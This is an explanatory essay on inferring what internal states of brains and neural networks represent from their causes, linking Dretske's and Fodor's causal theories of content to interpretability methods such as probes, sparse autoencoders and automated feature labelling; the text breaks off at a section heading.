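# Inferring what an internal state represents from what caused it

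## What it means to read a state from its causes

Brains and trained neural networks contain internal states that stand for things in the world. A pattern of firing in a person's visual system may stand for a dog, and so may a pattern of numbers inside a program that sorts photographs. One way to find out what such a state stands for is to ask what caused it, since nobody can tell just by inspecting the state. Philosophers of mind have worked on this idea since the 1970s in causal theories of mental content. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside trained AI systems, use it when they collect the inputs that activate part of a network and guess from them what that part represents.

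Tree rings are the usual example. A tree grows faster at some times of year than at others, so it adds one ring to its trunk each year. Someone who finds a stump with twelve rings can conclude that the tree lived for twelve years. The inference goes from a present structure (the rings), through an assumed process (one ring a year), to a past cause (twelve years of growth). The rings are a trace, a present state that carries information about a past cause. The medium is the wood together with the rules by which it grows and decays.

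The inference is weakest in its assumption about how the rings formed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that a tree adds one ring a year only when the weather is normal. In a bad enough year it may add none, so a stump with twelve rings could belong to a thirteen-year-old tree. The philosopher Dennis Stampe, who discussed the case in 1977, raised another possibility, quoted in Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984): "an army of some kind of borer" might produce the rings. An observer can't detect either problem by counting rings, and has to learn about droughts and insects from another source.

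### States and contents

A state's content is what the state represents. The state differs from its content as the lines on a map differ from the territory. Philosophers call whatever does the representing a vehicle. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing rate of one neuron or the activity of a population of neurons.

Interpretability researchers often blur the difference between an internal state and what it represents, because they use the word "feature" for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two well-known interpretability papers. In one, features are parts of the network that weights connect to each other, but a few pages later the same paper describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are properties of dogs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the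 confusion hides two research questions. One is which contents a network has learned to represent (does it represent dogs, or only fluffy-looking things?), and the other is where in the network a given content is located. The word "feature" is clearest when it refers only to a direction or unit in a network's activations that a researcher treats as one candidate representation.

Engineers call any internal encoding of data that a network can use a "representation," and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that this usage works well for engineering. Philosophers use the word more narrowly. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says a representation has to stand for something, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. Many states vary with things they do not stand for. A car's engine, for example, gets hotter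 on steep roads, but few people would call its temperature a representation of hills.

### The causal theory of content

In its simplest form, the causal theory holds that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. For example, a brain state is about dogs because dogs reliably cause it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern version of this idea to Stampe's 1977 paper, "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation". Stampe was arguing against the older idea that representations work by resemblance, and used the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both twins equally, but it is of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. Fodor adds two reasons to favor causation over resemblance. Resemblance runs in both directions, while causation runs in one, as representation does. A portrait represents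 its sitter, but the sitter does not represent the portrait. Causation also picks out individuals, since only one tiger made a given set of prints, however much another tiger resembles it.

Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* based the theory on information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* record that Stampe had looked for a causal relation between individual things, whereas Dretske looked for an informational one. His basic notion is indication. Twenty rings indicate that a tree is twenty years old, and a rising column of mercury indicates a rising temperature. Indication cannot be false. Dretske explains in *Epistemology and Information* that if a girl with red spots does not have measles, then her spots do not indicate measles, whatever anyone concludes from them, though they may indicate that she has eaten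 too many sweets. In contrast, the sentence "She has the measles" means the same thing whether or not she has measles.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the exact definition. Let r be a signal, and let k be what the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability that there is some, given the reading, is 1. This dependence must also rest on a law of some kind, not on coincidence. If two rooms happen to be at 72°F, the thermometer in one carries no information about the temperature of the other, because it would have shown 72°F however warm or cold the other room was.

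Dretske required a probability of exactly 1, which seems extremely strict, because lower probabilities can shrink over several steps. This matters to anyone who reads states at the end of a long process. Suppose that C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely. The probability of A given C may then be only about 83% (0.91 × 0.91), and it can keep falling with each further link, even if no single link is bad. If the probability is 1 at each step, it stays at 1 throughout. So if the sound in the hall carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske called this the xerox principle, after the copying machine.

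Hardly anything in nature has a probability of 1, since gauges stick and springs weaken. Dretske answered this objection by arguing that we always treat some background conditions (the "channel conditions") as fixed when we talk about information, and that possible changes in them do not count. If every logical possibility counted, no instrument would carry information about anything. Dretske admitted that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. This concession matters because the claim that a state indicates dogs depends on a list of conditions, usually unwritten, and two observers with different lists can disagree about the same state without either making a mistake.

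The mathematics for this approach comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures amounts of information in bits. In Dretske's example, eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job and send their employer a memo with the name of the person selected. Each employee is equally likely to be selected, so the draw generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. All 3 bits reach the employer if the memo is always right, and none do if the name on it has no statistical connection with the draw. Shannon's measure of the information that gets through is mutual information, which is an average over all the possible names and memos. It measures how much one end of the channel reveals about the other, but doesn't specify the content of a particular memo, such as that Herman lost the draw.

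Representation must involve more than indication, because representations can be wrong. A fox at dusk may set off the state that normally goes with dogs, and we would naturally say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. This is misrepresentation, in which a state is active although what it represents is absent. An indicator cannot be false, so a theory based only on indication cannot account for the mistake. To solve this, Stampe counted only what would cause the state under normal conditions, such as normal weather in the case of the tree. Dretske looked instead at learning, and identified the content of a belief with the kind of information that the underlying brain structure developed to carry. Fodor rejected both remedies because of what became known as the disjunction problem, the problem of explaining why such a state means "dog" and not "dog or fox at dusk".

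### Neural networks in outline

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, one for each unit (or "neuron"), and they vary with the input.

The weights are a second set of numbers, which determine how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. They stay fixed while the finished network is in use.

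Training sets the weights, normally by gradient descent. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It then repeats this with new batches. Nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle of the network will respond to. Landau and Keren describe how, in an image classifier, early layers may come to work as edge detectors while later ones become sensitive to parts of objects.

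A feature may be a single unit or a pattern across several units. The activations of a layer with a thousand units form a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and each direction in that space is a particular pattern across the units. Many researchers now think networks store features along directions almost at right angles to each other. This arrangement, called superposition, would let a layer hold more features than it has units.

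A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from the network's activations, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. If the probe does well on new photographs, the activations carry information about dogs in roughly Dretske's sense, but with a probability below 1. The probe's success does not show that the network uses that information.

A probe finds only the properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second model, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it turns an activation vector h into a code z, and then turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

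z = f(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d).

The W and b terms are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and f and g are simple fixed functions. The code z has many more entries than h, but training pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The method assumes that the activations are sparse combinations of some unknown set of features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, states this assumption explicitly.

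That assumption may fail, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) refers only to "candidate feature directions". Williams and colleagues point out that experimenters who choose different settings get finer or coarser sets of features from the same network, and have no agreed way to choose between them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation made it hard to tell how well the method works.

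Even a perfect dictionary would have unlabeled entries. To interpret an entry, researchers either look for the inputs that activate it most or add its direction to the activations and see how the output changes. The first method infers what the entry represents from what causes it to activate, as with the tree stump.

### The two histories of a state

The question "What caused this state?" has two answers in a trained network, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose an image classifier has a unit in a late layer that becomes strongly active when a photograph shows a dog's head. Researchers have found real units like this.

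Someone gives the network a photograph of a terrier, and the unit's activation jumps. The causal chain runs from the terrier to the light that reached the camera, then to the pixels, then to the edges and patches of fur that earlier layers detected, and finally to the unit. These are activating causes. The terrier is a distal cause, far back in the chain, while the pixels and the earlier layers are proximal causes. A researcher can study activating causes by experiment, for example by painting out the dog's ears and running the network again. This takes seconds and requires only the trained network.

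The network has a unit that responds to dogs' heads because of its training, not because of the terrier, which may have been born after training ended. The network was trained on a large set of labelled photographs, in which dogs' heads went with labels such as "terrier" and "spaniel", and a long series of updates adjusted the weights leading into this unit because doing so reduced the error. To study this history, a researcher needs the training data or checkpoints (copies of the weights that the developers saved during training), and neither comes with the finished weights.

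Suppose a blurred photograph of a fox activates the unit, although there were no foxes in the training photographs. If we consider only what activates the unit, we have to count foxes among the things it responds to, and we have no grounds for calling the response a mistake. The training history provides those grounds, but we cannot use it to determine what activated the unit this time, because the same history lies behind the response to the terrier.

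Training history can also give us reason to doubt what a unit represents when an ordinary test photograph would not. If every dog in the training set wore a collar, a unit that responded to collars would have reduced the error about as well as one that responded to heads. Showing the network another dog with a collar would not reveal which of the two the unit responds to.

Chalmers makes a related distinction between attitudes that are active at a given moment and standing attitudes, which a system has all along. For example, a person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. Chalmers suggests that a network's activations would encode its active attitudes and its weights would encode its standing ones. The training history explains the weights and, given those weights, activating causes explain the activations on one run.

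### Fixing a content and finding it out

A causal theory is about what gives a state its content. How an observer could find out that content is a separate question, but people often confuse the two because both involve causes.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, distinguished the question of how physical facts determine what a person believes, desires and means from the question of how anyone could find this out. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his physical history and all the causal dependences in his body, and who wants to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis used this investigator to dramatise the first question, "how do the facts determine these facts?", not to propose a method for getting to know people. He remarked that real investigators have all the same problems and more, because they lack most of the physical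 facts and have limited stamina, intelligence and memory.

Dretske made the same separation for indication. Tracks in the snow indicated a particular animal before anyone worked out which one. People discover what natural signs indicate, sometimes only "by patient investigation", and cannot change it by agreement, as they can the meaning of a word.

Some theories merge the two questions. The view Fodor calls epistemic access holds that a thing represents whatever one can find out from it. Fodor objects that this gets too many cases wrong. In a storm, one can learn about a barometer from the weather, but the weather does not represent the barometer. Similarly, if Chairman Mao had a double, anyone who knew about the double could learn from a portrait of Mao that the double was bald, but the portrait would still be of Mao. Fodor concludes that people can learn about Mao from the portrait because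 it is of Mao, and not the other way around. A successful probe shows that a researcher can learn about dogs from a layer's activations, but by Fodor's reasoning this is not enough to make the activations represent dogs.

Stampe's twins illustrate how a theory can settle what a state represents without helping an observer find out what that is. On the causal theory, the photograph is of Judy, but someone who finds it in a drawer fifty years later cannot tell that from the picture. They would have to trace the photographer, or find a date on the back from a week when Trudy was abroad.

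In one respect, a researcher studying a neural network is much closer to Lewis's ideal investigator than any neuroscientist is, because the researcher can inspect every weight and activation and run the network again on any input. The network's training history is harder to recover. Developers often release the weights without the training data, and the weights contain no list of the examples that shaped them. Teleosemantics holds that a state represents what selection or learning shaped it to track. If content does depend on training history, a researcher could know everything about the network as it is now and still have only indirect evidence of what its states represent.

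The theory can still guide the search. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who in 2023 turned criteria from theories of content into advice on which probes and interventions to use.

### Sources of false readings

A reading from causes can be false partly because a state usually has several candidate causes. In Fodor's example, the diameter of a coin in a pocket varies with both the air temperature and the owner's body temperature, and there seem to be no grounds for saying that it represents one rather than the other. Each cause is also a chain with several links. When someone sees a dog, the dog, the reflected light, the retinal image and early visual activity all lead to the same brain state. The distality problem is to explain why the state represents one of these links and not an earlier or later one.

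Information also gets lost. A drought year leaves no ring, and in other media traces fade or are overwritten by newer ones, so different histories can lead to the same present state. Finally, the observer may not know how the medium stores information. Someone who didn't know that trees add a ring each year could count the rings correctly and learn nothing about the tree's age. A researcher has much the same problem when reading a network one neuron at a time if its features lie along directions that span many neurons.

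## Listing what activates a state, and telling errors from broad meanings

To infer what a feature in a network represents from what activates it, researchers usually list the inputs that activate it most and label what they have in common, such as "dogs' heads". They then have to decide whether the feature represents everything on the list, or whether some of the activations were mistakes.

### How researchers label a feature

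Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, divide the procedure for sparse autoencoders into three steps:

1. They ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through a language model and recorded where each feature was active.
2. For each feature, they took 40 short passages that activated it, marked the tokens on which it was active, and asked a second language model to describe the pattern.
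3. They gave this label to a language model together with a mixture of passages, and asked it to predict which ones activate the feature.

A person can write the labels by hand, but autoencoders often have hundreds of thousands of features. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their automated setup could label a million features for $200.

The text used in the first step limits what anyone can find. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features were never active in the 10 million tokens. That share fell to 1% when Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

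The label also depends on which passages the labelling model is given in the second step. If it is given only those with the strongest activations, it tends to write a specific label that fits them and misses the weaker ones. Passages from the whole range lead to a label that covers more cases but may be too vague to be useful. As a compromise, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest activations plus five from each quarter of the range.

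The third step treats the label as a classifier that sorts inputs into those that activate the feature and those that don't. A label can be too broad or too narrow, which the research group EleutherAI illustrates using a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers all of the feature's activations, but low precision because it also covers many inputs that don't activate the feature. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall because it misses "stop" after "won't".

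Labels that are too broad are harder to detect than labels that are too narrow. The inactive passages in the test are usually random, and few of them contain the word "stop", so the broad label seems to work well. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and tests them on inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones.

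Another check is to write new text that fits the label and see whether it activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that failed. One feature's label in the public database Neuronpedia was about web development instructions, but text on that subject did not activate the feature at all. It turned out to respond to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature's label was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an AI agent that repeats this kind of check, writing examples that should and shouldn't activate the feature and then revising the label.

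Even an accurate label may not identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled and found that 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. The experts had called 101 different features "plural nouns". Picking out one feature from 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, but the labels supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves a reader with the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates.

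A low score can also mean either that the labelling model missed a simple pattern or that there isn't one. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that it is hard to separate the quality of the label from the quality of the feature.

### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a label can depend on the choice of dataset. The researchers gave BERT, an early language model from Google, 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They then looked at which ten sentences from a source most strongly activated a given neuron in the final layer.

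Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning within each dataset, but the meaning differed between datasets. The Quora sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were the top ones for a neuron, the top ones for a random direction in activation space, or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random draws. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

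The result for random directions is the most worrying for anyone who relies on such lists. A random direction's top sentences looked as meaningful as a neuron's, even though nobody had reason to think the direction stood for anything. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found a unit the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raised the same doubt about sparse autoencoders when it found that random baselines remained competitive with a fully trained autoencoder on four standard measures.

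Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences along a given direction differ between datasets. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the ten most extreme ones are likely to share a subject whatever the direction. Finally, some people see patterns more readily than others. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction on average, and another found 1.6.

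The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance, but only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. BERT seems to have some directions with a consistent meaning, but you can't identify them from ten sentences in one dataset.

Scores for autoencoder features are unstable in a similar way. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested features from two language models with four kinds of score, varying one part of the procedure at a time. When they drew a new random sample of activating examples from the same text, the ten best features on three of the scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance, or less. Average scores hardly changed, so they didn't reveal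 this instability. The scores also changed between two collections of general web text. Some dependence on the text is reasonable, since a feature may respond only to computer code, for example, but that is a much weaker reason for scores to differ between two general collections.

### Inputs that a feature misses

A list of activating inputs leaves out the inputs that should have activated the feature but did not. A feature labeled "harmful requests" might activate only on harmful requests and still fail to activate on most of them.

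*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how often this happens. The researchers collect 15 passages that activate a feature and have a language model write ten similar ones. They then run the new passages through the original network, and the feature's sensitivity is the fraction that activate it. They don't use a label at any stage, because a vague one would lead to unsuitable passages and make a good feature look insensitive.

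Most features scored well on sensitivity, but some with excellent labels did not. In a million-feature autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

To check that the new passages were similar enough, human judges compared passages with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. This is good evidence that the failures came from the features rather than the passages. However, the 6% share of well-labelled features with low sensitivity may not be typical, because the method excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, leaving only 2,061 of the 10,000 features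 originally sampled.

A missed input can be the autoencoder's mistake rather than the network's. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a feature that seems to track cities in the United States but is inactive on New York and Detroit, because more specific features for those cities are active instead. Since the autoencoder is trained to keep most features at zero, it drops the general feature when a specific one is enough. The network may still represent New York as an American city. Sensitivity also tended to be lower in larger dictionaries, which is another reason to suspect the autoencoder before the network.

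### The disjunction problem

Sensitivity concerns inputs that should activate a feature but do not. Inputs that activate a feature when they should not are much harder to identify.

Suppose a researcher shows 1,000 photographs to an image network, and one feature is active on 100 of them. Ninety of these show horses and ten show cows at night. The other 900 include 100 cows in daylight, but no horses and no cows at night. One researcher labels the feature "horse" and concludes that it was wrong ten times. Another labels it "horse or cow at night" and concludes that it was never wrong. The disjunction problem is that both researchers have the same list of activating inputs, so the list alone cannot show which label is correct.

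A simple score would be the percentage of activations that a label explains. "Horse" explains 90% and "horse or cow at night" explains 100%. Adding an alternative to a label can never lower this score. The score also can't identify errors, because any activation that looks like an error can be included in the label as another alternative.

Including the inactive photographs helps only up to a point:

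| Label | Activations explained (recall) | Labelled photographs that activate the feature (precision) | Mutual information with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 90% | 100% | 0.39 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 100% | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| Horse or cow | 100% | 50% | 0.27 bits |
| Anything | 100% | 10% | 0 bits |

Precision shows that "anything" and "horse or cow" are too broad. But "horse or cow at night" does at least as well as "horse" in every column, and its mutual information with the feature is the highest possible. A label scores higher on all these measures the better it matches the feature's activity, so the best-scoring label describes everything that activates the feature, including anything that activates it by mistake.

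Suppose the researcher adds 30 more cows at night that don't activate the feature. The precision of "horse or cow at night" falls to 77%, and "horse" now has the better balance of precision and recall. But if the horns were hidden on all ten original cows but visible on the new ones, the second researcher could change the label to "horse or cow at night with hidden horns" and get perfect precision and recall again.

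Penalising long labels favours the shorter label only when there are few photographs. The penalty for adding "or cow at night" is fixed, while the number of activations the shorter label leaves unexplained grows with the number of photographs, so the longer label eventually scores better again. A larger penalty only increases the number of photographs this takes. The next section covers a proof that no simple statistic can solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem.

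The usual way of choosing examples can hide whether the cows are errors or part of the feature's meaning. If the ten strongest activations are all horses, the labelling model will write "horse" without being shown a cow. Even if it is shown ten activations drawn at random from the 100, there is about a 33% chance that none is a cow. EleutherAI notes that weak activations tend to be less related to a feature's apparent meaning, which is a reason to give them less weight. But mistaken activations can be strong too, since a cow in the right pose might activate the feature as much as any horse.

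### Mixed features and mistaken ones

The alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen argue in their conversation *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025) that interpretability researchers have largely overlooked this problem.

Researchers call a feature polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and often take this as a sign that they haven't found the right units. Wentworth describes another possibility, in which a feature represents only horses but is sometimes active by mistake. The inputs that activate it would include horses, cows at night and perhaps other things, so it would look polysemantic. A researcher searching for a feature that is active exactly when there is a horse would reject this one, even though it represents horses.

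This could affect many features. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to sort all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each researcher judged some features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. This put 43% to 46% of the features in a category for those active on examples with no coherent pattern. These percentages are rough, because the classifier's labels agreed poorly with a later check of 233 features by one of the study's authors, who had help from a language model. In the same check, a rule based mainly on automatic scores counted 58% of the incoherent features as well explained.

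People therefore detected mixed features much better than the scores did. But they judged from activating examples, and a feature with one meaning and many errors could produce the same examples as a feature with no meaning. Kim and colleagues treat such features as failures of the autoencoder that retraining should fix. If Wentworth and Petersen are right about some of them, retraining might remove a useful feature.

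The diagnosis is only a possibility, though, and it doesn't tell a researcher which mixed features are really errors. A network also doesn't need a separate horse feature. It could recognise horses correctly every time by combining several mixed features, one for horses and submarines and another for horses and tables. It wouldn't be an error for those features to activate in response to a submarine or a table.

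Petersen adds that we need to be careful about whose standard we use to identify errors. When an image classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, we can call it an error because we want the classifier to recognise cats, but a theory of representation has to find a standard in the system itself. Wentworth and Petersen look for one in what training selected the state to do, an approach described in a later section.

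### Judging a state by its predictions

In the comments on the piece, one reader proposed instead that a state is mistaken if it leads the system to make bad predictions. Suppose a cow at night activates an observer's horse state. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse when someone shines a flashlight at the animal, the observer is wrong. If the observer thinks brown fur and black-and-white spots are equally likely, the state may just mean "horse or cow at night". The reader preferred this standard to one based on purpose because perceptions can be right or wrong even about things that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

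This standard can separate the two labels in the example. Suppose ten of the 90 horse photographs were also taken at night, and the network can predict what each scene would look like in daylight. The feature is active on 20 night photographs, half of which show horses. If the network gives horses and cows a probability of 50% each, it treats the feature as "horse or cow at night". If it gives horses a probability of 99%, it treats the feature as "horse" and is badly wrong half the time.

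We can measure how bad a prediction is by its loss in bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The even prediction has a loss of 1 bit per photograph. The confident one has a loss of almost 0 bits for a horse but 6.6 bits for a cow, or about 3.3 bits on average. Daylight photographs would be useless for this test because in daylight the feature is active only on horses, so both readings lead to the same prediction.

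So the proposal can reveal an error that counting activations could not. It works less well as a definition of error, because a bad prediction can come from elsewhere in the network. The feature might correctly detect a horse, and a later layer might then wrongly predict horns. A mistaken state can also lead to good predictions. If the feature mistakes a cow for a horse, the network can still correctly predict that the animal has four legs and eats grass. The researcher therefore has to test predictions that differ between horses and cows, and show that any failure comes from the feature and not from the layers that use it.

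This reasoning can also be circular. The network's prediction of a horse is itself a representation, and we could ask why it means "horse" and not "horse or cow at night". This isn't a serious problem if the prediction is a picture, since anyone can compare it with a photograph of the same animal in daylight, but if the prediction is another internal state, we still have to work out what that state means.

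Language models raise a further difficulty because they predict text. If a farmer mistakes a cow for a horse and writes about the "horse" in a diary, a model that reads the diary may activate its horse feature and predict the next words very well. The model has made no mistake by the standard of prediction, even though there was no horse. Petersen makes a similar point about a model that writes that the earth is flat. The model may be predicting the next token well, and we can call its statement false only by applying our own standard.

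To use this test, a researcher would need a set of ambiguous inputs and the truth about each one. They would then compare the network's predictions on those inputs with the feature active and with it switched off. The difference would show what the feature contributes.

### Dretske's learning period

Dretske answered the disjunction problem by dividing a state's history into a learning period and the time after it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a teacher trains an organism in good conditions to tell dogs from other things, until a state acquires the function of responding to dogs. If a fox activates the state after the learning period ends, the activation is an error, because foxes played no part in giving the state its function.

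In the horse example, whether the ten cows are errors would depend on the training photographs. They are errors if the feature learned to respond to horses from a training set with no cows at night, but they are part of its content if cows at night regularly activated it during training and nothing corrected this.

Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning stops. A child uses a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and may never finish learning it. This objection is weaker for a neural network, since developers stop updating the weights at a known step. It still partly applies, because they often train a finished model further for a new purpose. A feature may also settle into its final form long before training ends, so the researcher would have to choose which of these points to count as the end of learning.

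Fodor's second objection is harder to answer. Suppose the student had seen a fox just before the learning period ended. The fox would have activated the state then too, so we could just as well say that the student had learned to recognise "dog or fox". With a network, a researcher can try this by loading a checkpoint from just before the end of training and showing it a cow at night. The weights will be almost identical to the final ones, so the feature will almost certainly be active. A defender of Dretske has to reply that only inputs that actually occurred during training count, and explain why what happened to be in the training set should determine what the feature means.

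The theory can't appeal to the teacher's intention to teach the student about dogs, because that intention already has content, and the theory was supposed to explain content without assuming any. An image classifier's training data reflects the teacher's intentions through the labels people gave the photographs, but most of a language model's training text has no such labels.

The theory also depends on how strictly we apply Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1. If the feature was active 10,000 times late in training and cows caused three of those activations, the probability of a horse given the feature was 0.9997, so under the strict requirement the feature did not carry the information that there was a horse. Trained networks routinely make some errors, so this rule would give most of their features very broad contents. A researcher could accept 99% instead, but the choice of threshold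 would then partly determine the content.

Even if every activation during training came from a horse, the feature might not represent just horses, because every activation also fits the broader description "a horse, or a cow at night". Choosing the most specific description that fits would exclude the cows, but it could also exclude some horses. If all the training horses were brown, the feature would represent brown horses under that rule, and activating on a white horse would be an error.

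To apply Dretske's answer, an interpretability researcher would need to measure when the feature acquired its present pattern of responses and what activated it up to that point. The first measurement requires a series of checkpoints. The second requires running the training data through those checkpoints and counting the horses, cows at night and everything else that activated the feature.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

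Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, uses the way errors seem to depend on correct cases, rather than facts about the past. A cow at night activates the horse state only because it looks like a horse, and horses activate that state. If horses didn't activate it, the cow wouldn't either. But if cows stopped activating it, perhaps because the observer's night vision improved, horses still would. Fodor called this dependence asymmetric because it runs in only one direction.

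The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory as three conditions. Applied to the example, a state means "horse" if:

1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because horses do, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made the dogs salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivation does not mean "food". Researchers with access to training checkpoints might likewise find that a feature responded to horses early in training and only later to cows at night, but that order would not establish the kind of dependence Fodor had in mind.

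Fodor's theory handles some cases that are difficult for other theories. A question such as "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may activate someone's dog state with no dog around. That shouldn't make the state mean "dog or question about Fido", and on the theory it doesn't, because the question activates the state only because dogs do.

A researcher would test for asymmetric dependence by breaking connections in the network. Suppose that the feature receives input from a detector for manes and a detector for the outline of a large four-legged animal, and that either is enough to activate it. Horses in daylight trigger both detectors, while horses and cows at night trigger only the outline detector. If the researcher disables the outline detector, cows no longer activate the feature, but horses in daylight still do. To stop all horses from activating it, the researcher has to disable both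 detectors, which also stops cows from activating it. The response to cows therefore depends on the response to horses and not the other way round, so the feature means "horse".

Now suppose that the feature receives input from a horse detector and a separate detector for dark cowhide. The researcher can disable either detector without changing the feature's response to the other animal, so "horse or cow at night" is the better reading. The two networks could be active on the same 100 photographs, so the experiment provides evidence that the list of inputs does not.

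The result depends on which changes we allow. A researcher could probably retrain the first network to stop responding to horses but still respond to cows at night, perhaps by training it to detect horns. The response to cows would then no longer seem to depend on the response to horses. We could count only the smallest change that stops the response to horses, but there are many ways to measure the size of a change to a network, and Fodor's theory gives no rule for choosing between them.

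Direct intervention is another problem. Philosophers have pointed out that a microelectrode could activate a person's dog state whether or not dogs could, which violates the second condition. Interpretability researchers do the equivalent when they set a feature's activation by hand. Unless Fodor can exclude such causes, no feature that a researcher can manipulate would have content. Excluding them seems reasonable in practice, but the theory needs a reason to do so that does not already assume what the feature represents.

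The method also fails if the system cannot distinguish two causes. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once could not tell them apart and called both "jade". Anything that stopped one from activating a person's jade state would also have stopped the other. This dependence was symmetric, so on Fodor's theory the state could not mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". It could not mean "jade" either, because breaking the link with either mineral would also have broken the link with jade. Similarly, if a photograph of a cow on a very dark night has the same pixels as one of a horse, no change to the network can separate its responses to the two. The researcher would have to use clearer photographs and assume that the feature means the same thing in the dark.

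## Choosing which link of the causal chain a state stands for

If photographs of a horse and a cow on a dark night have the same pixels, a feature has to respond to both in the same way. We could then say that the feature represents a pattern of pixels rather than either animal. This is the distality problem, which also arises when the animals are well lit.

When someone sees a dog, the dog causes a pattern of activity on the retina, which in turn causes the belief that there is a dog. The belief seems to be about the dog, but the retinal state causes it just as reliably, so the simple causal theory gives no reason to say that the belief is about the dog rather than the retinal state. Likewise, a researcher who labels a late feature in a vision model "dog" has chosen the object, over the pixels and the earlier layers, as what the feature represents, often without noticing.

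Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, distinguish the distality problem from the disjunction problem by timing. In the disjunction problem, the candidates for what the state represents are alternatives at one point in the causal chain, such as "dog" and "dog or fox", whereas in the distality problem each candidate causes the next.

### Why the nearest cause does best

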